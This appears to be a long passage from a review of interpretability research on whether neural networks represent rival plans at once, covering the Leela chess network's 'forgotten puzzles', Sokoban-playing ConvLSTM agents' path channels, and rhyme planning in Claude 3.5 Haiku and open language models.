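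Removing the feature that registers White's pawn on g2 raised the checkmate's probability to 90.6%. A move's probability rises automatically when the logits of its rivals fall, but the logits reported by Lin and colleagues show that this explains only part of the increase. The pawn capture's logit fell from 2.26 to −0.79 and the other queen capture's from 1.95 to −2.24, while the checkmate's rose from 2.04 to 3.53. If the checkmate's logit had stayed at 2.04, its probability would have reached only about 68%. One feature near the start of the network therefore affects the logits of all three moves, but this doesn't show that one move's logit affects another's.

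Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the top two moves across many positions. When the moves' probabilities differed by no more than 0.2, the overlap was 8.39%, or roughly 15 features shared between the two lists of 100. When the top move led by at least 0.8, the overlap was only 1.63%. Features also influenced other features in the same move's pathway more than those in the other move's pathway. The researchers call this parallel reasoning, and it fits the separate routes Cruz saw in L12H12.

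However, the study measured each feature's influence by its effect on move probabilities, which must sum to one. When two moves hold nearly all the probability, a feature that raises one will usually lower the other. Few features could then rank as strongly supporting both, even if the network processed the two moves together. Each pathway also corresponds to a first move, and the overlap figures do not show whether it includes a follow-up move.

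Patching each of Cruz's positions separately would fill this gap. For each position, a researcher would prepare several altered boards that spoil both lines, then patch 3A alone, 3B alone and a few squares on neither line, all in the same layer, and record the logits of both first moves. Layer 10 would be a natural choice because the third move's square has a strong effect there in single-line puzzles. A position would count as containing both lines if, across most of the altered boards, patching 3A lowered A's logit and patching 3B lowered B's, each by clearly more than patching the other squares did.

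A scatter plot with one point per position would make the result easy to read, with the effect of 3A on A on one axis and the effect of 3B on B on the other. If Leela represents only one line per position, one of the two effects will always be near zero, so the points should lie close to the axes. If it represents both lines, many points should lie well away from both axes.

Some positions might fail this test because the network stores a second copy of the information elsewhere and does not need the one on 3B. Copying in the opposite direction, from the original board to the altered one, would help to find these positions. Both first moves have a low probability on the altered board. If restoring only the original vector on 3B raises the probability of move B but not move A, and restoring only the one on 3A does the reverse, then each square holds enough information to restore the first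 move of its own line.

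## Leela's correct line when it plays another move

Cruz looked for rival lines in positions where Leela rates two first moves about equally. Such lines might also appear where Leela finds a good move partway through its layers but then plays a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found puzzles whose solution Leela finds early and later discards. In a 2026 revision, they call these "forgotten puzzles" and test whether Leela still represents the solution when it plays another move.

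In most of the puzzles the study tested, Leela seems to represent the correct line even when it plays another move. A network's activations can therefore contain a line that the network does not play. However, the study did not look for a continuation of the move Leela did play, so it does not show that Leela represents two lines at once.

### Reading a policy from every layer

Leela normally produces its policy only after the last of its 15 layers. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020, extracts a policy from each earlier layer.

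Every layer updates the 64 square vectors twice, first by bringing in information from other squares and then by processing each square separately. After each update, Leela rescales the result:

h_new = norm(α·h_old + update)

Here h is a square's vector, α is a constant of about 2.34, and norm puts the vector's numbers on a standard scale. To read the policy after layer 8, for example, Sandmann and colleagues run the network normally up to that layer and set every later update to zero. The later layers then only rescale the vectors, and Leela's usual output stage converts them into move probabilities.

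This version of the lens has no trained parts. Some other versions train a decoder to reproduce the network's final output from its earlier layers, but such a decoder would learn to remove the disagreements that the researchers wanted to find.

The policies from the early layers play real but weak chess. In a tournament between layers, the policy read before the first layer had a rating of 351, the one after layer 10 had 1082, and the full network had 2268. (The numbering starts at 0, so layer 13 is the second to last.)

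In a sample of 10,000 positions from computer games, the policy was about as spread out in the early layers as in the late ones. But the ranking of the moves had little in common with the final ranking until around layer 12. Leela seems to mostly reorder candidate moves rather than start with many and steadily narrow them down, and much of the reordering happens late.

### One position, layer by layer

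In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate by giving up the queen. The queen captures on b1 with check, White recaptures, and a rook gives checkmate on a1. Leela instead advances a pawn to b5. The table gives the percentage probability of each move at six stages of the forward pass.

| Policy read after | Queen takes b1 (correct) | Pawn to b5 (played) | Knight takes b2 | Queen takes b2 | Rook takes b2 | All other moves |
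|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 62.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 11.4 | 17.3 | 7.5 |
| Layer 4 | 18.9 | 0.1 | 35.6 | 22.8 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| Layer 8 | 27.7 | 26.6 | 17.8 | 11.8 | 10.3 | 5.9 |
| Layer 12 | 41.8 | 33.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 23.2 |
| Layer 13 | 57.0 | 8.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 32.5 |
| Final layer | 36.0 | 36.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 26.8 |

Four moves share nearly all the probability after layer 4, and five share most of it after layer 8. The queen sacrifice has the highest probability at first, then the knight capture from layer 3, then the sacrifice again from layer 8. The pawn move ranks first only in the final layer, by about 0.1 percentage points. However, when Sandmann and colleagues gave Leela the position after each move as a new input, its estimated winning chances were 99.3% after the sacrifice and 0.2% after the pawn move.

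In another forgotten puzzle, the change is more abrupt. A queen sacrifice that forces checkmate has a probability of 88% after layer 12, 31% after layer 13 and 6% in the final policy. Leela instead plays a quiet queen retreat, whose probability is below 0.2% at every layer up to layer 12 and 37% in the final policy.

Probability also shifts from one move to another in puzzles that Leela solves. In one, a rook move falls from 52% after layer 12 to 0.2% at the end, while the correct knight sacrifice rises from 28% to 88%.

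These figures concern only first moves, so they don't show that Leela represents several lines. A middle layer can also favour the correct move for reasons unrelated to why it works. In the puzzle in the table, the queen sacrifice already has 63% after the first layer, before Leela has had much chance to compute the checkmate. Early layers often favour captures, and the solution happens to start with one.

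### Evidence for the line that Leela does not play

To test whether Leela also represents the moves that follow the correct first move, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the probing, patching and ablation experiments that Jenner and colleagues had run on solved puzzles. They again used the weaker network to remove easy puzzles. From the rest, they kept puzzles where the policy ranked the correct first move highest after some earlier layer but not after the final one.

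They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves in the solution a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. This shows that Leela can continue the line from a later position, but not that it represents the line in the original position.

The selection left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, while Leela solves 23,601 puzzles that pass the same difficulty filter. Forgetting is therefore common among hard puzzles, and the researchers saw it in every other Leela network they checked. In the forgotten puzzles, the final policy still gives the correct move an average probability of 17%, so an intervention could lower it further.

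The probe starts from the first move's target square, which the researchers supplied for forgotten puzzles because Leela does not play the correct first move in them. The probe predicted the third move with an accuracy of up to 79%, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Information about what would follow the sacrifice is therefore available at its target square, even though Leela does not play the sacrifice.

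The baseline probe on a random network, which reached only 15% in the original experiment by Jenner and colleagues, also did worse on forgotten puzzles than on solved ones. Some of the drop from 90% to 79% may therefore be because the third moves in forgotten puzzles are harder to guess from the board, rather than because Leela represents them less well.

As in solved puzzles, patching the third move's target square had an unusually large effect, which shrank after layer 11.

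Sandmann and colleagues also counted individual puzzles, because an average effect doesn't show how many puzzles have it. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's square reduced the correct move's log odds more than did 95% of patches to random squares. Of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for patching, 85.9% passed. About 5% would pass if the third move's square were no more important than a random one. The test somewhat favors finding look-ahead, because the third move's square may hold a piece or lie next to the king, while a random square may be empty and far from the pieces involved.

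The ablation results support the same conclusion. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, zeroing the single weight in L12H12 that links the third move's square to the first move's had a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the puzzle with the queen retreat, zeroing that single weight reduced the sacrifice's remaining probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

Making a rejected move less likely does not change what Leela plays. A stronger test is whether the information matters at an earlier layer, where the correct move still ranks first. In 2,068 of the puzzles with look-ahead, the correct move ranks first after layer 13. It lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles when the researchers zeroed the single weight in L12H12, and in 9.8% when they zeroed all the head's other weights.

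A head in layer 13 partly backs up L12H12. When the researchers zeroed the corresponding weight in both heads, the correct move stopped being the top-ranked move in 44.4% of cases. Zeroing the strongest other weight in each head had this effect in 7.5% of cases.

These figures are lower bounds, since information about the third move can take other routes. They show that in many puzzles, the middle layers favour the correct move partly because of what would follow it. In the rest, that preference may still come from something simpler, such as a general bias towards captures that give check.

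### Why the correct move loses

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgetting to a preference for safe play in the last layers. The solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, but Leela plays a quiet move in 68.3% of them. To test the explanation, they worked out a direction in the activations that reduces how much the opponent's threats affect Leela's play. When they shifted the activations in layer 13 along this direction, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

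The experiment supports their explanation, but it does not show that the shift only lets Leela play a line it had already worked out. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same shift let Leela solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Bold moves are often right in puzzles, so a push towards boldness can help even when Leela has not represented the solution. The shift let Leela solve 519 more puzzles, but it also made Leela fail 129 that it had previously solved.

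A result from layer 2 strengthens the case for an override. A similar shift there recovered the correct move in 240 forgotten puzzles, but the move's probability stayed close to its usual values through the middle layers. About three quarters of its gain in log odds came in the final layer. The shift seems to have mainly weakened the late preference for safety rather than improved the earlier computation.

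The researchers took the forgotten puzzles and ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on them. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, so the preference does not come from a training target that favours the wrong move. They suggest that Leela learned a preference that works well in ordinary games and applied it to positions where it fails.

Leela's estimate of its winning chances gives a further hint that the rejected move still counts for something. In principle, the value of a position to a player who chooses moves according to a policy is

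V(s) = sum over moves m of π(m) × V(s after m)

where π(m) is the probability of playing m. In the forgotten puzzles, Leela's direct estimate of its chance of winning averages 21.6%. Estimating the chance separately after every legal move, and weighting the results by the policy, gives 23.0%. The correct move contributes 12.8 points of this, more than half. Without it, the weighted average of the other moves would be only about 12%.

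Leela's direct estimate is therefore higher than we would expect if it ignored the correct move. But Leela could have learned how often positions of a certain kind lead to a win without working out which move wins, so the higher estimate does not require it to follow several lines and average their outcomes.

### One line and a safe fallback

The forgotten puzzles suggest that Leela can also represent lines that start with moves it doesn't play. Information about a later move in a line can be present, and can affect the probability of the line's first move, even when Leela plays a different move. A researcher who decodes a future move therefore can't assume that Leela will play towards it.

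But Leela might still represent only one line in each position. The forgotten puzzles fit Jenner's idea of a network that follows one promising line or falls back on a safe-looking move, except that here the promising line wins. In the puzzle in the table, Leela could have two candidate moves but represent a line for only one of them. It could represent the queen sacrifice through to checkmate, then play the pawn to b5 because quiet pawn moves are rarely disastrous.

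Sandmann and colleagues tested for the continuation of the correct move in each puzzle. They did not test whether the same activations represent a continuation of the move Leela plays.

### Looking for the other line

A researcher could look for this continuation by making Leela's chosen move on the board and running the network again to find the likely reply and Leela's next move. If Leela gives both moves a high probability, the played line has a definite third move to look for, as both lines do in Cruz's test. The four target squares should again be different.

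A quiet move often allows many reasonable replies, so there is no single continuation to look for. The best place to start would be the roughly 2,700 forgotten puzzles in which Leela's replacement move is not quiet.

The researcher would then apply two probes to the same layer of the same forward pass on the original puzzle. One would start from the target square of the correct first move, and the other from the target square of the move Leela plays. The researcher would use each probe to predict the third move of its line.

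Suppose the first probe were right in 79% of the puzzles and the second in 60% of the same puzzles. Both would then be right in at least 79 + 60 − 100 = 39% of them. This would avoid the problem with averages, because two probes with these accuracies could not succeed only in different puzzles.

The probes might still be computing plausible follow-ups from the board. To check this, the researcher could start a third probe from a legal move that has a clear continuation but almost no probability at any layer. If this probe did as well as the others, the activations would seem to contain information about what could follow almost any move, whether or not Leela was considering it.

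Patching the two third-move squares separately would then test whether Leela uses both continuations. If Leela represents one line and a fallback, patching the correct line's square should lower the logit of that line's first move, but patching the other line's square should not lower the logit of the other line's first move.

The two lines may appear at different layers. The queen retreat has almost no probability before layer 13, and by then the information about the sacrifice's follow-up has probably moved to the sacrifice's own target square. A test at layer 10 alone could therefore miss the retreat's continuation, and a test of only the third-move squares at layer 13 could miss the sacrifice's follow-up. To avoid this, the researcher would need to repeat the measurements at every layer and include the squares of the first moves.

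Researchers would have a better chance of finding two lines represented together in puzzles where both moves have substantial probability over several layers. In the puzzle in the table, the queen sacrifice and the pawn move each have at least 17% probability from layer 8 to layer 12. If the pawn move has a clear continuation, researchers could look for it in those five layers.

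## Rival box routes in Sokoban-playing networks

Plans are easier to study in Sokoban than in chess, where a line gives researchers only a few squares to test. A Sokoban box's route runs through a chain of neighbouring squares, and a network that represents the route should mark each of them. If the network represents two routes for one box, it should therefore mark two separate chains.

Three studies have looked for such trails. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found no simultaneous plans, Bush and colleagues described many plans growing in parallel, and the 2025 study of path channels found two rival routes for one box. The studies differed in the moments examined, the tools used and what counted as a second plan. The clearest pair of rival routes lasted only about four ticks, in a level the researchers had built to make both routes equally good.

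### A network laid out like its board

All three studies use the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), designed by Guez and colleagues. A ConvLSTM is a layer with a memory that it updates at every tick. It applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every square to combine that square's activations with those of its eight neighbours. The studies use DRC(3,3), which is named for its three layers and three ticks per step. Each layer has 32 channels, or grids of activations, for a total of 96. The last layer feeds back into the first at the next tick, so the network performs nine layers of computation in sequence before each action.

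A kernel reaches only one square in each direction, so most information spreads gradually across the board, though a shortcut also passes board-wide summaries to the next step. Researchers can watch a long route form over several ticks.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their 1.29-million-parameter network for two billion steps on 900,000 levels. It lost 0.1 points per step and gained 1 for each box placed on a target and 10 for finishing a level. Its training included no example plans. The network solves 76.6% of a medium-difficulty set of levels, and about 81% if the agent has to stand still for six steps first. Researchers call these thinking steps because the network keeps computing while the board stays the same.

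The other two studies use the same network, while Bush and colleagues trained their own network of the same design for 250 million steps. Some differences between their results and those of the other two studies could therefore come from the networks themselves.

### A route that changes over time

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used the same kind of box-direction probe as Bush and colleagues. It predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. The team then edited the activations to change the probe's prediction, and the agent's action changed to match in 49.3% of cases. The success rate was 82.5% when they counted edits that worked for any alternative direction that did not obviously ruin the level.

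The main hint of a second plan came from a box whose predicted route ran down and right before the network switched to another route. The published picture of this level overlays the probe's predictions from the whole episode, with darker arrows for more frequent predictions. The two routes it shows may therefore not have been active at the same time.

The network's plans also changed over time in two custom levels. In the level where the agent started down one of two equal paths and then turned back, a single edit on the first step was enough to make it commit to either path. In a nearly empty level, the researchers steered a box along a roundabout route for four steps. When they stopped, the network computed a shorter route from the box's new position and dropped the old one.

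The team also looked for a separate value attached to each plan. The network estimates how much reward it will collect, and a probe reading the whole board recovered this estimate almost perfectly. Probes reading one square at a time did worse, and their outputs showed no pattern that matched different plans. The number of thinking steps a level required also had little relation to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined to solve it. The team concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating and evaluating several plans.

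However, the probe's data excluded the first five steps, when the network seems to do much of its planning. The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, and most of these circles start in those five steps. The decoded plan improves faster during the circles than at other times, and giving the network six thinking steps removes about 75% of the circles that start early. The probe was also trained only on pushes that happened, so its training did little to make it detect routes the agent never took.

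### Parts of one plan or rivals for one box

Bush and colleagues examined the opening ticks. They call it "parallelized bidirectional search" when routes grow from boxes and targets at the same time. Their examples fall into four groups, only some of which involve rival routes.

| Example | What the probe shows | Could the agent carry out both? |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel growth | Routes to two different targets at the same tick | Generally yes |
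| Revised route | One route for a box, then another for the same box | No, but one replaces the other |
| Shared target | Routes for two boxes to one target at the same tick | No |
| Blocked corridor | A push that seals a corridor, alongside a path through it | No |

The five examples of parallel growth that Bush and colleagues give in their appendix mostly show parts of a plan. In four, the growing routes belong to two different targets, and they describe the fifth only as two parts of the plan. Two routes growing backward from different targets would become rivals if they reached the same box, but Bush and colleagues do not mention this in their descriptions.

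The original and revised routes are rivals because both are for the same box, but they appear one after the other. In one level, the shortest route takes a box down into a corridor, where it would block the agent's way to another box. The probe detects this route at the first tick, and a longer one replaces it over the following ticks. The two may overlap briefly during the change, but the probe gives only one direction per square, so it could not show two different pushes from the box's starting square.

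Routes to a shared target are closer to being simultaneous rivals. In one level, the probe found incompatible routes taking two boxes to the same target during the first three ticks. One of the boxes could not reach any other target, and over the next two ticks the other box's route switched to a different one. But each box had only one route, so the network seems to have held a single contradictory plan. Agents don't always resolve such contradictions. Taufeeque and colleagues show a level where the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target.

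The corridor levels produce a similar contradiction. One box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target seals the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. In the longest corridors, the agent's decoded path extends backward from the far end while the plan still includes this push. The push changes only after the path reaches the entrance. The agent solves at least half the levels with corridors of length 2 without any thinking steps, but needs three steps to solve that share at length 14.

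Bush and colleagues tested edits that write "never" along a short route and a direction onto the start of a longer one. They used two sets of 200 levels. In the first set, the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and in the second, it could push a box along a short or a long route to its target. When they edited the third layer, the agent used the long route in 98.8% of trials in the first set and 80.6% in the second. Edits based on untrained probes succeeded in 27.8% of trials in the first set and 4.1% in the second.

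These results show that the decoded plan affects behaviour, but not that the long route was present before the edit. The researchers marked only its first square, and the network filled in the rest. The network may have already represented the rest, or it may have built it in response to the edit. Timing could distinguish the two, because a stored route should appear along its whole length almost immediately, while a new one should spread gradually from the box and the target.

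Bush and colleagues added a wall across the network's planned route in five levels after the episode had begun. The network found another route each time, but formed it over the following steps, which indirectly suggests that it had no complete alternative ready. In five other levels, they removed a wall to open a shorter route. The plan changed in three of these but not in the other two. The researchers conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops looking for better ones.

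AI agents have since repeated part of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of six AI agents a trained Sokoban network and the main question from the study by Bush and colleagues, but withheld the findings and disabled web access. Du and Chung had divided the study's paper into 11 findings, and the teams recovered an average of 75.8% of them over three runs. The teams did best on the probing results and did not discover that the network plans in both directions. Du and Chung attribute such gaps to the agents' difficulty turning probe results into deeper explanations, so the omission is not evidence against two-way planning. The network's weights provide better evidence on whether it plans this way.

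### Reading routes from the path channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels by hand in *Interpreting learned search*, a version of the path-channel paper. They found 59 path channels, of which 20 represent box movements, 10 represent the agent's movements and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight mark objects such as targets, eight help to select the next action, and 21 have no clear meaning.

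Reading the channels directly shows rival routes better than using a probe that must choose one direction per square, because the "down" and "right" channels can both be high at the box's position.

To find where the network stores its plan between steps, the team replaced groups of channels with the values the network would compute from the previous observation alone, starting with an empty memory. This removed what the channels had carried over from earlier steps but kept their short-term computations. Replacing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, the team also replaced 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

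The path channels are therefore the natural place to look for rival routes, though the 10.5% drop shows the other channels also carry something useful. The figures do not measure how much of the loss, if any, comes from removing routes the agent would not have taken.

Routes start in the encoder, the first part of the network to process the board. Its weights mark squares in a straight line from each box and each target. Other kernels then extend these fragments one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They extend fragments more readily in a straight line than around a turn, and signals from walls and targets stop the extension. This is evidence for the two-way planning that Bush and colleagues inferred from their probes.

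### Two equal routes, tick by tick

For the level where a box can go down then right or right then down, Taufeeque and colleagues number steps and ticks from 0, so the three ticks in each step are 0, 1 and 2.

| Time | What the path channels show |
|---|---|
| Step 0, tick 1 | Both routes are visible, with similar "down" and "right" values on the box's square |
| The next three ticks | Fragments grow from the box and the target while the two directions compete |
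| Step 1, tick 2 | "Down" has won on the box's square |
| Step 2, tick 1 | The routes have finished growing, and the right-first route is being or has been suppressed |

The two directions therefore coexist on the box's square for about four ticks. The network outputs an action at the end of every step, so it had to choose its first action while both routes were still active. Rival routes can briefly outlast a single decision.

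Each channel strengthens itself as well as suppressing the others on its square. A simplified calculation shows why two routes don't stay level for long. Let d and r be the strengths of "down" and "right" on the box's square, and suppose that each round of computation changes them as follows:

d_new = 0.5d − 0.2r

r_new = 0.5r − 0.2d

The numbers 0.5 and 0.2 are roughly the average connection strengths that Taufeeque and colleagues measured. Subtracting and adding the two equations shows that each round multiplies the difference between d and r by 0.7 and their sum by 0.3. The difference therefore grows relative to the sum by a factor of about 2.3 per round. If d starts at 0.52 and r at 0.48, "down" is about three times as strong as "right" after three rounds, and r falls below zero after four. The real network also receives new input at every tick and passes its values through nonlinear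 functions, so the calculation does not predict the exact timing. In the network, "down" also strengthens itself slightly more than "right" does, which breaks an exact tie.

Cutting the connections between the two directions kept both routes active, so the right-first route must have been present in the normal run but suppressed by the "down" channels. If it had been fading for lack of support, cutting the connections would not have kept it active.

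The level is an imperfect test, however, because each route has only one bend, so straight lines from the box and the target are enough to draw both. The lines from the box run down and to the right, and those from the target run up and to the left. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the early appearance of both routes to the encoder, which draws such lines. The encoder also feeds every layer at every tick, so it could help keep both routes active after the connections are cut. The first picture may therefore show four fragments suggested by the board, without the network having worked out either route as a whole. Routes with two or more bends would be a stronger test because the encoder could not draw their middle sections this way.

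In another experiment, the researchers built a level with two longer routes, one of length 13 and one of length 7. At the start, they wrote both into the network's memory, each stopping two squares short of the target. The network extended both routes to the target. The longer route had stronger activations when it reached the target, and the network then removed the shorter one. When the researchers left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, the network kept the shorter one instead.

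This shows that the network can hold and extend two long rival routes at once, but the researchers had supplied most of each route. In the level with two equal routes, the network formed both without such help, though they were short.

The weights also hint that the box channels can represent several paths at once. Some kernels turn a box's route into steps for the agent by copying each push to the square where the agent must stand. According to the paper, these kernels also help to pick one path when a box could take several, which would be of little use if the box channels never represented more than one.

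### Later pushes over the same square

The long-term channels represent pushes roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. When two boxes are pushed over the same square at different times, these channels hold the second box's later push. The suppressing connections link only the short-term channels. If they also linked the long-term channels, the first box's push to the right would erase the second box's later push down.

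Taufeeque and colleagues traced how the network delays the later push. On the shared square, a long-term "down" channel constantly sends a signal to a short-term "down" channel, but the short-term "right" channel blocks it while the push to the right is still due. After that push, the "right" value disappears, which unblocks the signal and activates the short-term "down" channel.

The network can therefore represent two directions at the square for many steps, but these are parts of a plan. Counting every such square as a case of rival plans would greatly overestimate how often the network represents them.

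Since long-term channels escape the suppression, a rejected route could in principle linger there. The researchers recorded some signs of this in informal notes on the channels. They wrote that one long-term channel "seems to have alternate paths as well", and that removing it makes solutions slightly longer in some levels. For another channel, which combines several directions, they listed all possible paths leading to targets and suggested that it is probably involved in search during the first steps. They based these descriptions on visual inspection, marked some with question marks, and did not test them in the paper as evidence of rival plans.

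### How far the result extends

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more copies of the network from different random starting points to see whether the same mechanisms appeared. They labelled the channels automatically by testing how well each one predicted future movements. All four copies had short-term and long-term channels, and kernels that extend routes forward and backward. In most, each direction also strengthened itself and weakened the others. In the original network, this pattern was in place after about 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total.

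The replication covers the channels and the connections between them, but not the level with two equal routes, so the evidence that rival routes are active together still comes from one trained network. The other copies probably also activate rival routes together, because the suppressing connections would be useful for keeping two such routes from persisting, but this is still an inference.

The network can also develop rival routes one after another, as it does on a level of 20 by 20 squares, four times the area of the training levels. As a route grows backward from the target, it reaches a junction where it can continue straight or turn. Both directions receive some activation, but the straight branch is much more active, so the route continues that way. That branch later runs into a wall, and negative values spread back along it to the junction. The other branch becomes active enough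 to grow only after this happens. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network did not back up, and its plan went through the wall.

At this junction, the second direction was briefly present but did not develop into a route until the first had failed. The 2024 finding that plans change over time is therefore compatible with the 2025 finding that two routes can be active together. Which one a researcher sees may depend on how evenly matched the options are. Suppression takes several ticks when they are nearly equal, so both can grow, whereas a much weaker option barely starts to develop.

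The evidence suggests that DRC(3,3) can represent two rival routes for one box at the same time, for roughly the first one or two steps, before it settles on one. It can also hold incompatible routes for different boxes for a few ticks, and compatible pushes over the same square for much longer. It is unknown how often rival routes for one box occur in ordinary levels, because the researchers built both levels that show them most clearly.

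Such rival routes could be common. A box moving two squares down and two squares right across open floor has six shortest routes, and the wall in the middle of the opening example leaves only two. A researcher could find boxes in the standard level sets that have several equally short routes, each with at least two bends, and read the path channels along those routes during the first six ticks. The researcher could then compare them with similar-looking routes that a wall blocks. If the channels were active along the possible routes but not the blocked ones, the network would be representing real alternatives in the levels it was trained to solve.

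## Several possible rhymes inside a language model

Language models write one token at a time, and after almost any token the text could continue in many ways. Alternative plans are therefore hard to find, because a researcher seldom knows which continuations to look for. Rhyming couplets make the search easier because the second line has to end in a rhyme, so the researcher knows where a plan should lead and can list words that might end the line.

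In one couplet, a language model represented two possible end words before it began the second line. Most of the other models researchers have tested seem to represent the sound the line should end with, rather than particular words. None of the studies shows a model representing two alternative lines, including the words that would lead to each rhyme.

### Rabbit and habit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

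Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers expected to find no planning. They thought one pathway would favour words that made sense and another would favour words that rhymed, and that the two would meet only at the last word.

To check, Lindsey and colleagues needed to know what the model's activations represented. Between the model's attention layers are layers of artificial neurons that process each token separately, and many of these neurons respond to several unrelated things. The researchers trained a replacement for these layers with features that are easier to interpret, as Lin and colleagues later did for the chess network BT4. The language model's replacement, called a cross-layer transcoder, has 30 million features, only a few of which are active on any one token.

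The researchers then worked backwards from the output "rabbit" to find which features had raised its probability, and which earlier features had activated those. The resulting attribution graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because the replacement model is inexact and copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. The researchers therefore tested the graph by changing the features' activity in the original model.

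In the graph, features for the rhyming sound activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break (the newline token), before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote that the man's hunger was "a powerful habit".

In another test, the researchers suppressed both words and injected a feature for "green" from a different poem. This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The activations at the line break can therefore control how the line ends. Because the researchers supplied the word, the test doesn't measure how often the model has two candidates of its own.

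Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned. Across all the prompts they tried, not just poems, the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter, and they describe their published examples as success cases. The detailed evidence for two rival words comes only from the carrot couplet.

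The features may also represent something broader than a word. In a poem about rain, injecting "rabbit" produced a line ending in "hare". In the carrot couplet, the carrot could therefore be partly responsible for activating the "rabbit" features. But the rhyme must also contribute, since both candidates trace back to features for the rhyming sound in the graph.

### Two end points but one lead-up

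The line can end in only one of the two words, "rabbit" or "habit", but features for both are active on the same token in the same forward pass. It is less clear whether the "habit" features affected the outcome. After the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model may have used "habit" because the "habit" features were already active, or it may have used the sound to find a new rhyme.

Suppressing "rabbit" alone, and then "rabbit" and "habit" together, would help distinguish these explanations. If "habit" ended the line much less often when both were suppressed, its features were probably contributing. The comparison should include a third rhyme with no active features, because suppressing one word automatically raises the probability of the others, as it does with Leela's moves.

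There is also evidence that the model wrote towards its planned ending, "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "like" in the second line and found that the "rabbit" features had activated features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable.

However, the model may not have represented the words "like a starving" at the line break. It computes "like" in the forward pass that follows "His hunger was", when its attention layers can still retrieve the "rabbit" features from the line break. It could represent only the last word in advance and work out the words before it one at a time. The words leading up to "habit" appeared only after the researchers had suppressed "rabbit".

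The graph for "like" shows only what affected the probability of "like", so it could also have missed support for a word leading to a different rhyme. If the "habit" features were supporting "a" at the same time, as the start of "a powerful habit", a researcher would need a second graph traced from "a" to see it.

A rejected word can also remain available for longer than a rejected route in the Sokoban network. A language model of this kind doesn't revise the activations of earlier tokens, so the "habit" features stay at the line break even after the model has written "like a starving", though the model may stop using them at later tokens.

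### Constraints, candidates and continuations

A model could represent three different things about a line it has not yet written.

| What the model represents | Example at the line break | Expected effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| A constraint | The line ends with the sound "-it" | All the rhyming words become less likely |
| A candidate word | The line ends in "rabbit" | "Rabbit" becomes less likely relative to "habit" |
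| A planned continuation | The line ends in "like a starving rabbit" | The lead-up changes, even if the end word stays the same |

A feature for the ending "-ight" is a constraint that many words satisfy, such as "night", "light", "bright" and "flight", rather than a list of those words. A model can check whether a word satisfies the constraint without having represented that word beforehand, just as a person can look for a red car without having a particular one in mind.

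A simple model of the last word makes the difference measurable. Suppose that each word's logit has two parts:

logit of w = c(w) + r, if w ends in "-ight"

logit of w = c(w), otherwise

Here c(w) is how well the word fits the rest of the line, and r is the strength of the constraint. Since r is the same for "night" and "light", it cancels when we compare them:

p(night) / p(light) = exp(c(night) − c(light))

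If c is 2 for "night" and 1 for "light", "night" is about 2.7 times as likely as "light", however strong the constraint is. A constraint can therefore make a rhyme more likely without favouring either word. A candidate feature for "night" would change the ratio.

Suppressing Haiku's "rabbit" features led the model to write a different word with the same rhyme, so by this test the features are more than a constraint.

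Next-token probabilities aren't a set of plans either. "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" and "His hunger was a powerful habit" have the same first three words, so a model could give "His" a probability of 100% at the line break while representing both endings. At the fourth word, it might split its probability between "like" and "a" because it represents both endings, or just because both words often follow "was".

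### Rhyme sounds in open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, looked for planning in 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They used 10 rhyme sounds and 105 opening lines for each. To steer a model from one sound to another, they calculated a vector from 85 openings per sound:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activation for the new sound − average activation for the old sound)

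They added this vector at one token near the end of the first line, then let the model write the second line. Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models, though less well in a few that rhymed poorly to begin with. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, two of Google's open models.

The steering also affected the words before the rhyme. After an opening that ended in "wing", Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

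To test whether such lead-ups prepared for the rhyme, they removed the first line and the final word, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. In every model, lines written without steering led to the original rhyme sound more often than chance. Lines written under steering generally led to the new sound about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one.

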